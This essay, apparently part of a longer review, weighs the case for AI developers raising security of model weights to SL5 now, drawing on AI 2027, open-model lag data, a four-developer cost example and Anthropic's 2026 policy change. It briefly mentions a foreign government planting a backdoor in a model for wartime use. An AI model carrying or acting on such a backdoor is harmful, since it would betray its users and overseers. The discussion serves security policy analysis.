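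*AI 2027* illustrates most of the premises in one episode. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has security at about SL3 when it trains Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of its research into better algorithms. Chinese companies are roughly six months behind. China's spies think they may get only one chance to steal the company's weights, so China's leaders have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government, which adds security requirements to its contract, but too late to stop China from copying the weights in under two hours. The company limits outgoing data only after the theft. This fairly cheap step makes another theft of the same kind take more than three months.

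The episode is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a theft will happen. It is also at least as good an argument for cheap measures as for SL5, since limiting outgoing data a few months earlier might have prevented the theft.

### Whether powerful AI is near

In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered it a real possibility that AGI would arrive in three to four years, between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Forecasts have since moved towards Aschenbrenner's dates, and several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

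The argument needs only a real possibility, so someone who sees a 20% chance before 2029 can accept the premise. But too close a date weakens the rest of the argument. A three-year programme that began when Aschenbrenner wrote would finish in June 2027, while one that begins in December 2026 will finish at the end of 2029.

### Whether theft matters when followers are close

A thief gains little from stealing a model if they could soon build or download a comparable one. Open-weight models provide the best public evidence of how soon that would be.

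Raschka measures how far each open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the first day a public closed model scored as high on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

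Public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can prepare for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a wider gap on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Who measured | What they compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general index | 3 months |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, same index | 6 months |
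| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Rosen and Covino | China's AI industry as a whole | 7–8 months |

On these figures, several American and Chinese companies could build an AI that automates research less than a year after the first company does. Stealing the first such AI would then save a rival less than a year.

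Kolter (2025), a machine learning professor on OpenAI's board, raised a related objection in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, pointing out that SL5 can't stop distillation and that a rival might then publish the weights of its imitation. He therefore expected SL5 to solve only a small part of the problem. He also thought AI able to replace some human workers could run at SL3, because the main danger from theft would be commercial rather than catastrophic.

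The usual reply is that a few months' lead becomes more valuable when AI speeds up research. Stein-Perlman estimates that AI that made a company's staff ten times as fast would make overall progress about three times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose a developer has such a model and its nearest rival will need three months to build one. In those three months, the developer makes as much progress as it would have made in nine months at the old pace. If the rival steals the model on the first day, it can work at the same speed, and the developer may not extend its lead. For this reason, Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expects a six-month lead to start mattering more to companies.

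A thief still needs chips to run the model. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and has to work hard to get Agent-2 running efficiently. A state with few chips would gain much less from a theft than the calculation suggests.

The gap between public models also understates how much a rival would gain from a theft, because a spy would target the company's strongest internal model. If that model is six months ahead of the public frontier, a rival three months behind the frontier would gain nine months. The rival may also have unreleased models, which would make the gain smaller.

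Open-weight models also may not keep following this closely once models are dangerous. Kolter hopes that companies won't publish a model that could take over the world by itself. If they stop publishing at that point, theft becomes the main way for terrorists and smaller states to get such a model.

Aschenbrenner had a much longer lead in mind. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, for instance through an extra six months of safety research, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their algorithmic secrets, which he thought could be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

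No such lead has appeared in public models. Raschka puts the gap for major open-weight releases at 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo in 2026. The small gap could mean that developers failed to protect their secrets, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but published research, distillation and independent discovery would produce the same result. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can tell how much each contributed.

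SL5 would therefore probably protect a lead of months. That lead would matter a great deal if AI is about to speed up research several times over, and much less otherwise. Even with that speedup, a developer with a three-month lead couldn't spend six months on extra safety work and stay ahead unless its rivals slowed down too.

The argument about leads also leaves out sabotage, which threatens even a developer with no lead at all.

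### Whether any system can stop a leading state

Aschenbrenner himself cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still get the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring China's chances below 10%. RAND's most pessimistic experts doubt that any system would seriously hinder such an attack. If they are right, years of work on SL5 would fail against the attacker it is meant to stop.

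Strong security can be worthwhile even if one state still steals the model. Suppose that, besides a leading state, ten less capable groups want a model and each has a 10% chance of stealing it. Better security doesn't change the leading state's chance but cuts each group's to 1%. The chance that at least one of the ten gets the model then falls from 65% to about 10%. A leading state that has stolen a dangerous model also has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, so its theft would not necessarily give everyone access.

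Aschenbrenner adds that developers don't have to withstand a state's greatest possible effort from the first day. In 2024 he thought China's leaders hadn't yet grasped how important AGI would be, so security only had to stay ahead of the effort spies were making at the time. This helps a developer that improves its security steadily, but nobody outside an intelligence agency knows when spies will increase their effort.

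These replies justify SL4 better than SL5. They offer little reassurance to people whose main fear is that China will obtain a model that automates AI research, because China is the attacker most likely to succeed. For those people, the case for hardening depends on SL5 working, and nobody will know whether it does until someone has built an SL5 facility and let skilled attackers test it.

### Whether the work has to start early

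Dean gives the most optimistic estimate of the lead time, about 12 months for a developer to raise the security of its weights from SL3 to SL5 once the US government made it a top priority. If that is right, most developers could put off even the slow work for now.

However, that estimate is for an emergency. In *AI 2027*, the effort begins after China has stolen Agent-2, when AI is becoming better than people at cybersecurity. Protecting algorithmic secrets to the same level takes until 2028, because many employees could repeat them from memory. Respondents to polls at AI security workshops also tended to think SL5 would take more than six months, even with the government's full support.

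Others expect it to take much longer. Stein-Perlman thinks doing it in less than a couple of years would probably be too expensive. Buck Shlegeris, who interviewed Kolter, had heard from security specialists that construction alone would take at least five years, and from people at AI companies that he should expect superintelligence in about three. Kolter thought sufficient security was possible within three years, but only with a lot of work.

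Even Dean's 12 months would require an early start. If abilities double every six months, the effort has to begin when models are a quarter as capable as the dangerous ones. At that point, few governments would make it a top priority unless a theft had already alarmed them.

Aschenbrenner also argues for starting early because he expects the government to insist on strict security eventually. Developers that have tightened their rules step by step would then lose less research time than those that have to change everything at once. This is plausible, but it supports rehearsing strict rules with a few teams rather than imposing them on everyone years ahead.

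### Whether to act alone

The last premise is the hardest to defend, because a developer pays for its own security while much of the benefit goes to other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits until the war comes, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for protection.

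Rivals make the problem worse. Suppose four developers each have a model that can automate AI research. Over a year, a state has a 40% chance of stealing the model from a developer with ordinary security and a 5% chance of stealing it from one with SL5. If the state steals any of the four models, each developer loses $10 billion and the rest of the world loses much more. SL5 costs each developer $2 billion.

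| Developers with SL5 | Chance that the state gets at least one model | What the latest one to adopt SL5 gains for itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | |
| One | 79.5% | $0.8 billion |
| Two | 67.5% | $1.2 billion |
| Three | 48.6% | $1.9 billion |
| Four | 18.5% | $3.0 billion |

No developer wants to be the first to adopt SL5, because it would spend $2 billion to gain only $0.8 billion while the state could still steal from the other three. If all four adopt it, each gains $6.8 billion for its $2 billion. None then wants to drop out, because that would save $2 billion but cost $3 billion.

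With these numbers, an agreement between the four developers would hold as long as they trusted each other. But a developer can't easily show its rivals how secure it is, as Stein-Perlman points out, so each will reasonably worry that the others are cutting corners. A developer that suspects even one of the others of cheating expects to gain only $1.9 billion from its own SL5, less than it pays for it. Suspicion could therefore break up the agreement even if nobody was cheating.

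If SL5 cost each of the four labs $4 billion, trust wouldn't be enough to keep them all in. They would still be better off if they all adopted it, but each would do even better by dropping out while the other three carried on. Only a subsidy or a law could keep them from dropping out.

The example treats the four models as equally good. A developer far ahead of the rest has a stronger reason to act alone, because a state would much rather have that developer's model than anyone else's.

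Aschenbrenner calls the situation a tragedy of the commons. A 10% slowdown might hurt a developer that accepted it alone, but he thinks the country would clearly be better off doing research at 90% speed with its secrets safe than at full speed with all of them stolen. The advantage is smaller if spies would get only some of the secrets, or if rivals would learn most of them in other ways.

Acting alone also costs a developer much less if it only prepares for SL5, and what it learns would make SL5 cheaper for other developers. Stein-Perlman thinks strong security might also help a company become the government's favoured partner.

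### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic dropped its commitment to SL4 in February 2026 largely because of this problem. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that the overall risk depends on what every leading developer does. It said that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In explaining *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also cited RAND to argue that a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements.

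The old commitment had always depended partly on competitors. Karnofsky pointed out in his post on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Stein-Perlman quotes comparable clauses from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, provided it admitted this publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would reduce the risk only if all relevant companies provided similar protection.

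Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real but think that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, the company should campaign harder for strong regulation if nothing else can solve it. Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation didn't look likely.

Under the February policy, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if the cost was similar. Otherwise, it would go beyond its existing protections if other companies did so, or if it had a clear lead. A promise to match is useful once one developer has improved its protection, but four developers that all made the promise could wait for each other indefinitely. The promise also requires strong evidence of what the competitor has done, which is hard to get when companies keep their security secret.

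Stein-Perlman asks each developer to publish, without waiting for others, the level of security it would consider right if it had no competitors, then say openly when it falls short and call for everyone to improve together. Anthropic partly does this in its recommendations for the industry. It calls for roughly SL4 once models can automate AI research, whereas Stein-Perlman regards anything below SL5 as very inadequate for models that greatly speed up that research.

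### Public money, shared standards and law

Governments could change the calculation for all developers at once. The proposals differ mainly in who pays and whether companies have a choice.

- Public funding. Under Nevo's plan, taxpayers would pay for much of the research and construction, so strong security would cost companies less.
- Shared standards. Rosen and Covino propose that the White House work with the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and CAISI on standards for high-security data centres. The agencies would also run a small pilot with industry to measure the cost, and the NSA would help developers detect threats if they volunteered.
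- Rewards. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level.
- Law. A government could require strong security above a certain level of ability. Williams and Freund note that companies' voluntary frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

In the example with four developers, a subsidy of $1.3 billion would persuade the first to adopt SL5. Standards and rewards would do more to help the later ones, who mostly need to know that the others are taking part. All of the schemes need somebody to check that developers comply. Nevo's plan includes quarterly attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. If the agencies told every developer which of the others had passed, without giving details, they would remove much of the suspicion that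 breaks up agreements.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post from July 2024, objects to government involvement, arguing that treating AI as a matter of national security makes a dangerous race between countries more likely. The objection applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner's hope of keeping America ahead than to keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, which China's government presumably also wants. Theft can also intensify a race. In *AI 2027*, the US responds to the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

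### Three positions that people run together

"Hardening now" can mean activating SL5 now, preparing for it now, or fixing ordinary weaknesses first.

| Position | Who is closest to it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Activate SL5 now | Aschenbrenner, for algorithmic secrets | States already want what developers have enough to make it a top priority |
| Prepare for SL5 now | Stein-Perlman, Nevo, Thiergart, and Aschenbrenner for weights | SL5 takes years, works, and may be necessary within a few years |
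| Fix ordinary weaknesses first | Anthropic in its 2026 decisions, Kolter in part | Ordinary attacks are the main danger for now, or SL5 would use the same staff and come too late |

Hardly anyone wants developers to activate SL5 for their weights today. Some of the equipment doesn't exist, and Stein-Perlman says strong security isn't necessary yet. Even Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would have done little for China. But he wanted much stronger protection for algorithmic secrets immediately, because he expected developers to discover the key methods for AGI years before they built it.

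Preparation has the most support. The five premises also lead to it more directly than to activation, because a long lead time is a reason to start building but doesn't determine when researchers should begin working under strict rules.

Anthropic's decision to postpone its study of isolated networks in favour of general improvements is the clearest example of putting ordinary security first. Kolter only partly shares this position, since he thinks SL3 may be enough for some very useful AI but also wants developers to make substantial progress on security. Aschenbrenner also recommends quick improvements as a first step. He points to trading firms that keep their methods secret, even though an employee could wipe out a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation.

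Many objections count against only one of the positions. The objection that SL5 would slow research is a strong argument against activating it now but a weak one against ordering chips. If states aren't yet making AI developers a top priority, that also counts against early activation, but not against preparing for when they do. Doubt that SL5 can stop a leading state counts against both activation and preparation, but not against ordinary repairs.

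People who want to prepare now and people who want ordinary repairs first disagree mostly about staff and lead times. A developer with separate staff for each job can do both at once; otherwise, the repairs should usually come first. If Dean's 12-month timeline proved realistic without a theft to prompt the work, a developer could safely postpone much more of the preparation than under the usual estimates of two to five years.
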